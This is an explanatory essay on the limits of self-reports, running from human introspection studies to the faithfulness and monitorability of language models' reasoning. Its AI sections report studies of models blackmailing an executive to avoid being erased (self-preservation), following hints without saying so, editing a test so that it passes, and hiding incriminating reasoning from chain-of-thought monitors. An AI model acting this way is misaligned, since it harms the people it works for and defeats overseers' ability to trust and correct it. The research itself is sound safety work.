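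Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people asked what caused their behaviour or judgments pick a cause that seems plausible, as an onlooker would, rather than recalling it from memory. To test this, Nisbett and Bellows had participants read an application for a job as a crisis counsellor, varying five facts such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each fact had affected their ratings. The researchers measured the real effects by comparing the ratings of participants who had read a given fact with those of participants who had not. They also asked observers who had not seen the application to guess how each fact would affect the ratings.

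| Quality rated | Correlation of participants' reports with observers' guesses | Correlation of participants' reports with real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Likability | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Participants and observers were both right about what had affected the participants' ratings of intelligence. For the other three qualities, the participants' reports resembled the observers' guesses and were largely unrelated to the actual effects. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even an accurate report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

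The correlations are less precise than they look because each compares only five pairs of averages. Averages can also hide individuals who identified their own reasons correctly. Critics who reanalysed the data argued that the original statistical tests were inappropriate and that participants had some access to their own reasons.

Ericsson and Simon accepted most of the findings but denied that they discredit thinking aloud. A shopper who saw the stockings in one order never compared her choice with the one she would have made in another order, so her memory doesn't contain the answer and she has to infer it when asked. Nisbett and Wilson had already conceded much of this. They granted that people know what they are attending to and what they plan to do, and that their own studies did not show what people could report if interrupted during a decision.

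Both sides can be right, but then a true report of someone's reasons may not fully explain their action. A shopper thinking aloud might truthfully say that the last pair felt softer without mentioning that its position influenced her. As with Othello, her motivating reason would be only part of the explanation.

### Defending a choice one did not make

The stocking study shows that shoppers were wrong as a group, but it doesn't identify which of them were wrong. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to identify individuals. An experimenter showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some of the choices, he handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. For three of the fifteen pairs, he used a card trick to hand over the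 other photograph instead.

Participants noticed 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, or at most 26% counting those who said afterwards that they had noticed something. They missed swaps between dissimilar faces about as often as between similar ones. The researchers call this choice blindness. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) present choice blindness as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which many researchers had cited but none had turned into a programme of experiments.

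Three raters, who did not know which explanations followed a swap, scored them for emotion, detail and certainty. They found no difference between explanations of real choices and of swapped ones. Some participants praised a feature that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman, so that feature cannot have been a reason for their choice. Others praised the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph they were holding, so they must have been remembering the original face.

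Some people may notice the swap and keep quiet. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe et al., 2025) found that participants' pupils widened after swaps, including those they did not report, and concluded that people detect the swap but hesitate to mention it. Petter Johansson had earlier told the British Psychological Society that interviews after his experiment ruled out fear of speaking up. But someone who has just defended a choice she did not make may also be reluctant to admit to an interviewer that she noticed the swap.

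A person's pupils may widen in response to a swap that she hasn't consciously noticed, so wider pupils don't prove that she was aware of it. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments in which participants reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed less reliable, which is separate evidence that the social setting matters. Participants may have felt freer to point out a mistake, or they may have watched the experimenter more closely.

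On either interpretation, the experiments cast doubt on the explanations a person gives someone else after choosing, while looking at the face she supposedly chose. They did not test what she would have said while she was still comparing the faces.

### Going back over one incident

Researchers who study work often cannot interrupt it, so they ask people about it afterwards. They can reduce the risk that people will invent causes by asking about a particular event. In the 1950s, the psychologist John Flanagan described how interviewers asked pilots returning from combat to recall one occasion when they had felt badly disoriented and say what they had seen, heard or felt that brought it on. Ericsson and Simon prefer questions about a particular event to questions about how people generally do something, because general questions invite people to theorise.

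Gary Klein and his colleagues developed Flanagan's approach into the critical decision method, which they used with the fire commanders who seldom compared options. The interviewer takes an expert through one real incident several times.

1. The expert chooses a difficult incident in which her own decisions mattered, and tells the story without interruption.
2. The interviewer tells it back to her. Together they correct it, put the events on a timeline and mark each point at which she could have acted differently.
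3. They return to each of these points. The interviewer asks what she noticed, what she expected, what she was trying to achieve, which options she considered and whether the situation reminded her of an earlier one.
4. The interviewer asks what she would have done if some detail had been different, or what a novice might have missed.

The researchers code the transcript one decision at a time, recording the cues and goals the expert mentions and whether she compared any options.

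The method has helped researchers find cues that experts cannot name at first. In the early 1990s, Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter interviewed nurses who had spotted infections in premature babies early. The nurses tended to attribute this to intuition or experience. When they reviewed particular cases, they described specific signs, many of which were missing from the medical literature of the time. Doctors can check whether such signs predict infection, even if a nurse is wrong about which one alerted her.

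In the second and third passes, the interviewer asks the expert to recall one event, as Ericsson and Simon recommend, but often months or years later. Going over the story again may bring back forgotten details. It may also lead the expert to fill gaps with what she would normally do, and the interviewer usually has no recording to compare with her account. The questions in the fourth pass are hypothetical, so her answers may be good advice, but they can't be memories of what she thought at the time.

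### What experts leave out

Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods, including Klein's, for working out the knowledge and decisions that a job requires. Trainers use it because experts leave out some of what they know when they teach. Typically, an analyst asks several experts separately how they carry out a task, codes each transcript as a list of steps and decisions, and merges the lists. The experts then correct the result. The analyst can also compare each expert's list with the merged one to measure what that expert left out.

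Maura Sullivan and colleagues at the University of Southern California studied how surgeons explain an emergency operation that opens a patient's airway through the neck. They filmed three surgeons teaching it and compared what each one said with a merged list of 46 steps. On average, the surgeons left out 51% of the actions, 71% of the relevant clinical knowledge and 73% of the decisions. In later interviews, the surgeons described 44% of the steps without prompting and 66% with it, which still left out about a third.

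The study covered only three surgeons and one operation, and the list contained only five decisions. A surgeon may also skip a step when teaching because it seems obvious, while still being able to describe it. The standard consists of what experts say, so it lacks anything that all of them omitted. It may also include a step that one surgeon uses and another does not need, in which case the second surgeon has omitted nothing.

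Practice probably causes many of the omissions in experts' accounts of their reasoning. Ericsson and Simon compare a practised skill to a compiled computer program, which has been translated into a form that runs faster but no longer shows its intermediate steps. A beginner may be able to report a step that an expert performs without noticing. Asking several experts helps because they do not all omit the same steps.

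### An arithmetic game with 640 players

Coding transcripts by hand takes so long that classic think-aloud studies often had only a few participants. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) automated the coding. They asked 640 people to think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which players add, subtract, multiply and divide four numbers to make 24. Another 60 people played without being asked to speak.

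A program transcribed the recordings, and a language model turned each transcript into a search graph. Each point on the graph is a set of numbers the player still has, such as 1, 2, 5 and 8, and each line is an operation that turns one set into another.

| What the player says | What the graph records |
|---|---|
| "Five plus eight is thirteen" | A line from {1, 2, 5, 8} to {1, 2, 13} |
| "No. Three times eight would do it" | A subgoal, drawn backwards from 24 to {3, 8} |
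| "Five minus two is three" | A line from {1, 2, 5, 8} to {1, 3, 8} |
| "Times one is still three" | A line from {1, 3, 8} to {3, 8} |
| "Times eight, twenty-four" | A line from {3, 8} to 24 |

Two of the researchers also coded 50 of the transcripts by hand, which took each about eight hours. At that pace, coding all the usable transcripts would have taken 816 hours. The best language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, coded them all in under two hours for $74. Its graphs agreed with the human coders' graphs somewhat less than the two coders' graphs agreed with each other.

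People who thought aloud solved 49% of the problems, compared with 53% for those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance. The people who thought aloud took about seven seconds longer per problem. The same problems were hard for both groups, which suggests that speaking did not change how people approached them.

The graphs helped explain some of the failures. Players solved only 20% of the problems that require division, compared with 59% of the rest. In 47% of the failures on these division problems, the player never mentioned dividing. We can't tell from a wrong answer alone whether a player rejected division or never considered it. The transcripts suggest that many players didn't think of it, although some may have considered it without saying so.

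Players rarely worked backwards from 24, setting a subgoal in 9% of trials. They succeeded more often when they set one subgoal than when they set none (65% versus 53%). But this difference was weaker or absent when the researchers did the coding with two other language models, which made more errors.

Wurgaft and colleagues had to discard nearly a fifth of the recordings because they contained nothing relevant to the game. If people go quiet when they are struggling, the remaining transcripts may underrepresent the hardest moments. The graphs also leave out some useful thoughts, such as "There has to be some multiplication here," which the researchers could not code because it is neither an operation nor a subgoal. Like the puzzle-solving model, the coding scheme assumes that the player is searching, which is reasonable for a game with fixed numbers and a definite goal.

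### Skilled, fast and social action

The same scheme would record little about a fire commander who recognises a situation and acts at once. His graph would have one line, and the researcher would learn nothing about the cues he recognised. Ericsson and Simon report that people tend not to mention information that leads them straight to an action, and that chess grandmasters' reports have similar gaps.

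People also have trouble explaining physical skills. In an early study, people could often solve a mechanical puzzle several times and still give only a rough account of how they did it. A golfer can explain her choice of club before a shot, but the swing is too quick for her to describe as it happens. *Investigating the Comparative Suitability of Traditional and Task-Specific Think Aloud Training* compared ways of teaching people to think aloud about golf. Its results support the standard training, although participants found training with golf examples clearer.

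Asking experts to explain more may change what they do. In one study, clinical psychologists took two or three times as long to judge patients' profiles when they had to think aloud and answer requests for explanation, and they seemed to weigh the information differently. For an action that lasts a few seconds, it is better to ask for a report immediately afterwards, while some of the person's thoughts are still in short-term memory. This can recover what she noticed, but not steps that never reached her attention.

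In social action, speaking can change the situation. A negotiator cannot announce that she would accept less while the other side is listening. Suchman's pairs of photocopier users avoided part of this problem because they had to talk to each other anyway. But people may not tell a partner about a doubt or motive they would rather keep private.

A person may also be unaware of how others affect her. Bibb Latané and John Darley staged emergencies, varied the number of witnesses, and recorded who helped. They found that the more witnesses there were, the less likely each one was to help. Nisbett and Wilson recount that the pair asked participants about this in every way they could think of, and that participants kept denying that the other witnesses had influenced them. People who only read about the experiments also predicted that the number of witnesses would make no difference.

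## Drawing out the reasons of AI agents

An evaluator can check the reasons a language model gives for its actions by rerunning it from the same starting point with part of the situation changed, as Anthropic did after its security incidents. Latané and Darley could not do this with a bystander, because they could not return her to the start of an emergency and remove the other witnesses to see whether she then helped.

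### Faithful, necessary and monitorable

Faithfulness is the degree to which stated reasoning reflects what produced the answer or action. Researchers can't yet read most of a model's inner workings, so they usually look for behaviour that the stated reasoning cannot explain. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes one sign, in which a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and argues for it differently each time. For example, it might say yes both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked whether it is shorter. Each argument may sound fine alone, but something the model did not mention, perhaps a leaning towards "yes", probably affected at least one answer.

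Two other properties, necessity and monitorability, are easier to test. Reasoning is necessary if the model could not have reached its answer without writing it out. It is monitorable if a reader can use it to predict a chosen property of the model's behavior. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of such property: what influenced an answer, which steps led to it, and whether the output is harmful.

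An agent's written reasoning can have one of these properties without the others. Suppose the coding agent that changed 10.50 to 10.49 writes that the expected total looks outdated and that it will edit the test. A reader can predict the edit from this text even if the stated reason is false, so the text is monitorable in that respect. It is faithful only if a belief that the total was outdated led to the edit. If the agent would have made the same edit without writing anything, the text was not necessary.

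### Planting a hint

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models questions that contained a clue pointing to one of the answers, such as an expert's supposed opinion. The models tended to follow the clue without mentioning it in their explanations, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers never mentioned the position of the stockings.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a later version of this test on 12 models that anyone can download.

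1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Choose one of the wrong options at random, and ask again with a hint that points to it.
3. If the model switches to that option, count the hint as having influenced it.
4. Check whether the reasoning in those runs acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced runs in which the model acknowledges the hint. Young took the design from a 2025 Anthropic study. In that study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so brevity does not explain the omissions. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

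Young's rates were higher, averaging 70% and ranging from 40% to 90% across the models. A model's size did not predict its rate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75%, nearly twice its earlier figure. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that his judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgement. A faithfulness rate therefore depends on the test as well as the model.

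The choice of judge alone makes a large difference to the results. Young's main judge was a language model that classified whether the reasoning relied on the hint. His second method first searched the reasoning for telltale words, such as "professor", and counted any match as an acknowledgement.

| What the hint claimed | Reasoning relied on the hint | A matching mention was enough |
|---|---|---|
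| The model had chosen this option before | 36% | 69% |
| A Stanford professor favours this option | 54% | 97% |
| Data attached to the question gives this answer | 70% | 60% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 78% | 81% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79% | 88% |

The models almost always mentioned the professor, but in about half of the cases they apparently presented the answer as their own conclusion. A mention is enough for an evaluator who wants a warning that the professor came up, but not for one who wants to know why the model chose the answer.

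Models admitted using hints that involved breaking rules more often than hints that involved social pressure. An earlier study that Young cites found a larger gap on logic puzzles, where DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 95% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model may mention a hint because it seems harmful, but use a helpful-looking one without comment. If so, evaluators can infer least from a model's silence about the influences it treats as normal.

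An evaluator who reads only the final answer will miss most of the acknowledgements. By a rough keyword count, models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in about 88% of influenced runs, but in their final answer in only 29%. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and zero. Young describes this as suppression, but the prompt asked the models to select exactly one answer, and a short reply has little room to explain influences.

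Young ran each question once with each hint and once without, so a few switches may have had nothing to do with what the hint said. A model that is almost equally likely to give either of two answers can switch after any small change to the prompt. His method would count such a run as unfaithful if the model didn't mention the hint, even though the hint's content didn't cause the switch.

### Cutting and altering the text

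Evaluators can also test whether a model relies on its written reasoning by altering that reasoning. Suppose a model is asked how many days a man who writes 20 pages a day will take to write three books of 400 pages. It writes that 3 × 400 = 1,200 and that 1,200/20 = 60, and answers 60 days. The evaluator can cut the text off after the first step and make the model answer at once. If it still answers 60, it did not need to write the second step. The evaluator can also change 1,200 to 1,400 and let the model continue. It will answer 70 if it relies on the text and 60 if it ignores it.

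In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut short the written reasoning of Claude models or put errors into it. The models' answers depended on this reasoning much more in some tasks than in others. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) recounts that the models could often still reach the right answer after these changes.

An unchanged answer has two possible explanations. The model may have settled on 60 before it wrote anything, as the agent in Okcu and colleagues' grid often settled on a move before it stated one in its reasoning. Or it may have detected that 3 × 400 isn't 1,400 and corrected the mistake, in which case it was reading its own reasoning carefully. A changed answer shows that the text had an effect, but factors missing from the text may have affected the answer too.

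In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) measured a further weakness of handwritten changes. They inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into the reasoning of models that were about to threaten someone. Sentences that the researchers wrote or took from other runs barely changed what the models finally did. Sentences with the same meaning that the model produced at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated the threats. Models often ignored or quickly reversed a thought that didn't fit what they had been writing. A handwritten edit that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that the idea doesn't matter. This doubt doesn't apply to Anthropic's inserted thoughts about whether the internet was real, because they did change what its research model did.

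### An AI system about to be replaced

Macar and colleagues took their main case from Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*. The model plays Alex, an AI assistant with access to the email of a fictional company. It learns that the new technology chief, Kyle Johnson, will erase it at five o'clock and install a system with different priorities. It also learns that he is having an affair and fears for his marriage. The session begins seven minutes before the erasure. The chief executive cannot be reached, only Johnson can stop the erasure, and a colleague writes that he has run out of ideas for changing Johnson's mind.

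The model is prompted to consider what its situation means for its ability to pursue its goals. It is also given a place to think and told that nobody else will see what it writes there. In some runs, models threatened to expose the affair unless Johnson cancelled the erasure. Their reasoning sometimes included statements like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", so a reader might naturally conclude that a wish to survive drove the blackmail.

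Macar and colleagues used resampling, in which a model continues many times from a chosen point in its own reasoning. For each of four models, they took 20 runs that ended in blackmail.

1. Cut the reasoning just before a chosen sentence and let the model continue 100 times.
2. Keep the continuations in which the next sentence means something different.
3. If the same idea comes back later, cut the text there and continue again. The number of cuts it takes to get rid of the idea is its resilience.
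4. Compare the outcomes when the idea never appears with those when the sentence is in place.

They sorted outcomes into six kinds, from open blackmail to acceptance, and measured the change as

D = Σ p′(o)·log(p′(o)/p(o))

Here p(o) is the share of runs that end in outcome o with the sentence in place, and p′(o) is the share without the idea. The distance is zero if removing the idea doesn't change these shares. Ortega and Braun use the same distance to measure the amount of thinking.

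Statements about survival were the easiest to remove, usually within one to four cuts. Removing them changed the outcomes by only 0.001 to 0.003. If a model blackmailed in half its runs, 0.003 would mean a change of about 4 percentage points. Sentences that formed a plan, such as one proposing an email to Johnson about his affair, had more influence. Macar and colleagues suggest that the remarks about survival were mostly justifications added to a decision that came from spotting the leverage and planning how to use it.

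That is good evidence about the statements, but weaker evidence about the motive. A model that plans to make Johnson cancel the erasure must already be trying to prevent it. Even after the researchers remove every sentence about survival, the prompt still describes the threat, and a model could pursue its survival without saying so. Macar and colleagues accept that the models' internal states might differ from their text, and do not claim to have settled whether self-preservation motivated the models. A more direct test would keep the affair and the plea for ideas but leave out the erasure.

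The models might also have seen the scenario as a puzzle with one solution, as Gemini sometimes did with a similar story. Either way, an evaluator who quoted the line about survival as the reason for the blackmail would be relying on a sentence that made almost no difference.

### Reasoning that is needed but incomplete

Some researchers argue that unfaithful reasoning is mainly a problem on easy tasks. If a model can answer without writing anything, its text may only justify an answer it already has. If the task is too hard for that, the model has to reason in the text, where a reader can follow it. Scott Emmons and colleagues found in 2025 that when models needed their written reasoning, monitors caught nearly everything they were meant to detect.

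Bürger and colleagues tested this argument on hard problems, including the diagnosis of thyroid disease. They counted reasoning as necessary if the model would give the same answer less than 1% of the time when made to answer at once. They then removed one fact from the patient's record and compared the results. If p₁ is the rate of correct diagnoses with the fact and p₀ the rate without it, the fact must have influenced at least this share of the correct diagnoses:

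R = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁

Suppose a model is right 50% of the time when the record includes the patient's sex and 40% of the time when it doesn't. Then R is 0.2, so sex contributed to at least a fifth of the correct diagnoses. If the model's reasoning mentions sex as a factor in only 2% of them, it does so at most a tenth as often as it should.

On one medical task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that needed reasoning, and a clinical detail influenced at least 24%. These influences almost never appeared in the reasoning. Doctors often have good reason to consider a patient's sex, so the models may have been right to use it. The models could hardly ever give these answers without the reasoning, so they cannot have been justifying answers they already had.

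The result assumes that a fact with a sizeable effect is important enough to mention, and it covers only four models from two families. It still refutes the simple rule that necessary reasoning is monitorable. Bürger and colleagues propose asking instead how much reasoning the influence itself requires. For example, a model may need a long text to convert laboratory values but take the patient's sex into account in a single step. They expect the text to reveal an influence when the model has to spend many consecutive steps on it, and they think Emmons and colleagues probably tested such cases. They have not yet tested this prediction themselves.

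Macar and colleagues found one way an unmentioned influence can work. They took runs in which a model had followed a professor's hint without mentioning it, and copied the reasoning, a few sentences at a time, into a prompt that contained no hint. The more of the reasoning the prompt included, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually without a sudden jump at any sentence. Some of this increase was inevitable, since the researchers had selected runs that led to that answer. But across all their runs, the word "Wait", which often marks a second thought, appeared 30% less often with a hint than without one. In what they call nudged reasoning, the hint makes the model slightly more likely to recall one fact than another, or to let a weak step pass, so there may be no single false statement for a reader to find.

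They found a similar pattern when Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese model, decided whether to interview job candidates. The researchers changed only the name on each CV, to suggest a Black woman or a white man. The model gave ordinary reasons, such as the candidate being overqualified, but it gave them at different rates for different names. On average, these differences accounted for about 78% of the name's effect on the decision, although the link was statistically significant for only five of the eight CVs. Nobody could have detected the effect from one assessment, but it appeared when the researchers compared hundreds.

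In all these cases, a plan is easier to detect from the text than a bias. Ericsson and Simon's theory predicts much the same for people's verbal reports.

### Asking for the weights

An evaluator can also question a model about its reasons after the fact, but to check the answers she has to know the true reasons. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, arranged this by giving models preferences of the researchers' own design. They trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on the choices of 100 imaginary people. One, called Macbeth, was always choosing between flats. Each person weighed five features, and the researchers drew every weight at random between −100 and +100. The person chose the option with the higher score:

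score = Σ wᵢ·xᵢ

Here xᵢ is how much of feature i an option has, and wᵢ is the weight on that feature. Suppose there are only two features, and Macbeth gives natural light a weight of 80 and floor area a weight of −40. A flat with 0.9 units of light and 0.5 of area scores 72 − 20 = 52. A second flat with 0.6 of light and 0.1 of area scores 48 − 4 = 44, so he chooses the first flat.

The researchers showed the models 50 choices by each person but never the weights. They then had the models make new choices as each person and estimated the weights the models were using. The estimated weights correlated at 0.84 or better with the intended ones. The researchers also asked the models how heavily they were weighing each feature, in separate conversations so that the models could not look back at their choices.

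| Correlation with the weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by the original models, without the training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports by the trained models | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after practice in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

For the last row, the researchers trained the models to report the correct weights for half of the people and tested them on the other half. They also report that this training made the models better at describing preferences nobody had trained into them.

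The first row provides the comparison that Nisbett and Wilson called for, because the original models are in the position of outsiders guessing what someone like Macbeth would care about. The trained models did far better, so their reports contained real but incomplete information about how they chose. A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports accounted for about 29% of the variation in the weights, and a correlation of 0.74 means about 55%. Some of the unexplained variation may be noise in the estimated weights.

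It is unclear how the models were able to report the weights. Their reports may have drawn on whatever produces their choices, or the training may have taught them a description of each person along with the choices. Plunkett and colleagues take no position on which explanation is right. The difference may not matter to an evaluator who only wants to know the weights, but it matters if she hopes to use the same questions to find reasons that nobody trained into a model. The preferences in this study were also harmless, so the models had no evident reason to misreport them.

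*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a less encouraging test, in which researchers inserted a thought into a model's reasoning and looked at whether the model would disclose its influence. The thought told the model to leave out something its answer would normally include, such as a mention of Einstein. Some thoughts gave a mild reason, for instance that pseudo-scientific groups had adopted his name, while others declared a hatred of humans. As the title indicates, the thoughts affected the answers, but the models did not disclose this. The test resembles Johansson and Hall's swapped photographs, except that the evaluator replaces part of the reasoning instead of the outcome. A model may not treat an inserted thought as its own, so its failure to disclose one doesn't show how it would describe reasoning it had produced itself.

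### Reading beliefs and goals from inside

The philosopher David Chalmers would like evaluators to depend less on models' statements. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposes explaining AI systems by finding their propositional attitudes. A propositional attitude combines a proposition, such as "members of some group are often refused loans", with an attitude towards it, such as belief or desire. A bank's system that believes this proposition may simply be well informed, but one that has it as a goal is discriminating.

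An evaluator therefore needs more than a list of the concepts active inside a model. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Chalmers's long-term aim is a thought log, a running record of a system's most important attitudes. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, a judgement that a certain queen move gives an 80% chance of winning, and the resulting goal of making that move. A fuller version would link each attitude to the earlier ones that led to it, and so record the system's reasons.

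No existing method comes close to achieving this. Chalmers judges the existing methods by two principles from the philosophy of mind. The first is that an internal pattern represents whatever it carries information about. The second is that what a pattern represents depends on what the system uses it for. Probes rely mainly on the first. Researchers trained a probe to tell from a network's activity whether a given square of an Othello board held a black or a white piece. They then changed the activity to indicate the other colour, and the network's moves changed accordingly. This showed that the network was using the information as well as containing it.

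A probe can find only what its makers trained it to look for, and they need to know the right answers to train it. Those answers are easy to get for an Othello board but hard to get for most real situations. Probes work for states that resemble beliefs, but nobody has shown how to extend them to goals.

Another method, the sparse autoencoder, breaks a model's activity into millions of features without anyone specifying them beforehand. One feature in a Claude model responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model kept talking about the bridge. These features mostly correspond to concepts, and researchers have only begun to work out how a model combines concepts such as "Greg" and "Italy" into the proposition that Greg lives in Italy. Chalmers also considers chains of thought, which have the advantage of already being in sentences, but he regards them as too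 often unfaithful and too incomplete to serve as a thought log.

Chalmers argues that even a thermostat represents the temperature and has a target, and that states like these can explain behaviour whether or not they are mental. His approach can therefore apply to AI systems even if they have no minds, and so no beliefs or desires. Unlike Dennett, he also wants evidence from the system's mechanism, which could help researchers choose between explanations that fit the behaviour equally well.

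### When stated reasoning was informative in 2026

Reading a model's internal activity already works fairly well for narrower questions. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) compared small models that wrote out their reasoning with others that reasoned in internal states and wrote only the answer. They trained all of them to exploit hints, then tried to detect when a hint had changed an answer. The most consistent detector across both kinds of model was a probe of the internal activity at the point where the model gave its answer.

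On arithmetic questions, reading the text worked as well as the probe. A model that had taken its answer from the hint often wrote steps that led to a different number. The text was less useful on common-sense questions, because a plausible argument can be made for almost any answer. The probe was less reliable on unfamiliar common-sense questions. It had also been trained on cases where the researchers knew whether the hint had affected the answer, and an evaluator investigating a real incident has few such cases.

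The largest models have meanwhile become harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published in September, reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the accompanying technical report, which calls the decrease "substantial" and finds it across most output lengths.

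Much of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, so it shows what the model can do more than what it usually does. OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than GPT-5.6 Sol, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But if the flags depended partly on the chain of thought, Astra could have received fewer of them in part because its chain of thought reveals less. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to check models that don't rely on reading their reasoning.

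Its researchers have not established why monitorability fell. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing each word. The experts it interviewed feared that other companies would take the design further, until models did most of their reasoning where nobody could read it, though they did not claim that it had necessarily made Astra's reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard.

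### What an evaluator can do with a model and not with a person

Each of these methods has a counterpart in research on people.

| Method for models | Nearest method for people | What only the model allows |
|---|---|---|
| Plant a hint | Change the order of the stockings | Asking the same subject again with no memory of the first time |
| Cut or alter the reasoning | Interrupt someone who is thinking aloud | Deleting a thought or replacing it with another |
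| Resample from a sentence | Ask an expert what she would have done if a detail had been different | Running the alternative hundreds of times |
| Train preferences and ask for them | Compare reports with measured effects, as in the job-application study | Setting the true weights in advance, and training the subject to report them |
| Probe internal activity | Measure the pupils or the brain | Recording every number, and changing some to see what follows |

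A model's written reasoning also differs as evidence from a person's think-aloud protocol. What people say as they work is mostly a by-product of thinking they would have done anyway, but a model often does worse on a hard problem when it can't write. In those cases the text is part of the reasoning, and changing it can change the result, so an evaluator can learn more by altering the text than by asking whether it is sincere.

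With a card trick, Johansson and Hall could show that one person's explanation was false, but rerunning a model with and without a hint normally gives only rates. The reruns may show that the hint influenced at least a quarter of the runs that ended in option B, but not which ones. An evaluator can be sure that the hint influenced a particular run only if the model never chooses B without it.

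## Language models as models of human reasoning

If language models behaved as people do, they could replace human subjects in experiments that would be slow or expensive to run with people. Such similar behavior is plausible because the models learn from text that people wrote. But a model could match people's choices without reasoning as they do, much as Shah and colleagues' neural network predicted actions without recovering the preferences behind them. Researchers therefore need to test a model's choices and its reasoning separately.

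### Fitting a model to ten million choices

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata et al., 2025) describes Centaur, a language model trained to predict what people do in psychological experiments. To train it, the researchers first rewrote 160 experiments in plain English, including the instructions, what each participant saw and what each one chose. The resulting dataset, Psych-101, covers 60,092 people and 10.7 million choices. In one experiment, people choose repeatedly between two slot machines, and the text records each choice and the points it earned.

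The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model from Meta, by continuing its training on the new data. They left its original parameters unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the total. Training adjusted the new parameters so that the model assigned higher probability to the choices people had made. The rest of the text served only as context, so training did not reward Centaur for predicting the instructions.

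They trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest and on experiments outside Psych-101. Like Chan and colleagues, they used log loss, here based on the probability a model assigned to the choice a person made. The table converts each score back into a typical probability, so higher is better.

| Test | Centaur | Llama before fine-tuning | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
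| New people, familiar experiments | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Slot-machine task with a third option | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.19 | 0.15 | None available |

Psychologists built each specialised model for a single kind of task, such as choosing between gambles. Centaur beat these models in all but one of the familiar experiments. In the third row, the specialised model did little better than guessing among three options, so Centaur's large lead there partly reflects how poorly that model performed after the change.

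In these tests, the researchers gave Centaur a person's earlier choices and had it predict the next one. They also let it play some games by itself, feeding its own choices back to it. In one slot-machine task, it earned 54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8 for people. In another task, as among real players, some of its simulated players planned ahead, some just repeated whatever had been rewarded, and others did a bit of both. *Centaur*, a 2024 preprint by Binz, Akata and colleagues, also reports that people tended to take longer over choices that Centaur predicted with less certainty.

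### Predicting choices without knowing the task

A model can predict choices fairly well without using information about what they involve. If someone repeats her previous choice 80% of the time, a predictor that uses only this fact would score a typical probability of 0.61, which is better than the specialised models' average in the first row of the table.

Xie and Zhu raised this worry in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*. They removed crucial information from the instructions and found that Centaur still did much better than the specialised models. Liu and Ding (2025) went further in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, using the four tasks on which Centaur had done best.

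| What Centaur saw | Tasks on which it beat the specialised model |
|---|---|
| The record of the trials, without instructions | 4 of 4 |
| The same record, with a false instruction always to press J | 4 of 4 |
| Only the sequence of keys that the person pressed | 2 of 4 |

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on statistical cues and doesn't truly understand instructions. But Centaur did use the text that the altered versions left out to some extent, since it predicted best on all four tasks when it had the original version.

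The first two rows are weaker evidence than they look. In a task about planting trees, the record describes each tree and gives the points that planting it would have earned, so a reader could work out most of the task without instructions. Centaur is also meant to predict the choices of people who never saw the instruction to press J, so once the record shows someone pressing other keys, a good predictor should ignore that instruction.

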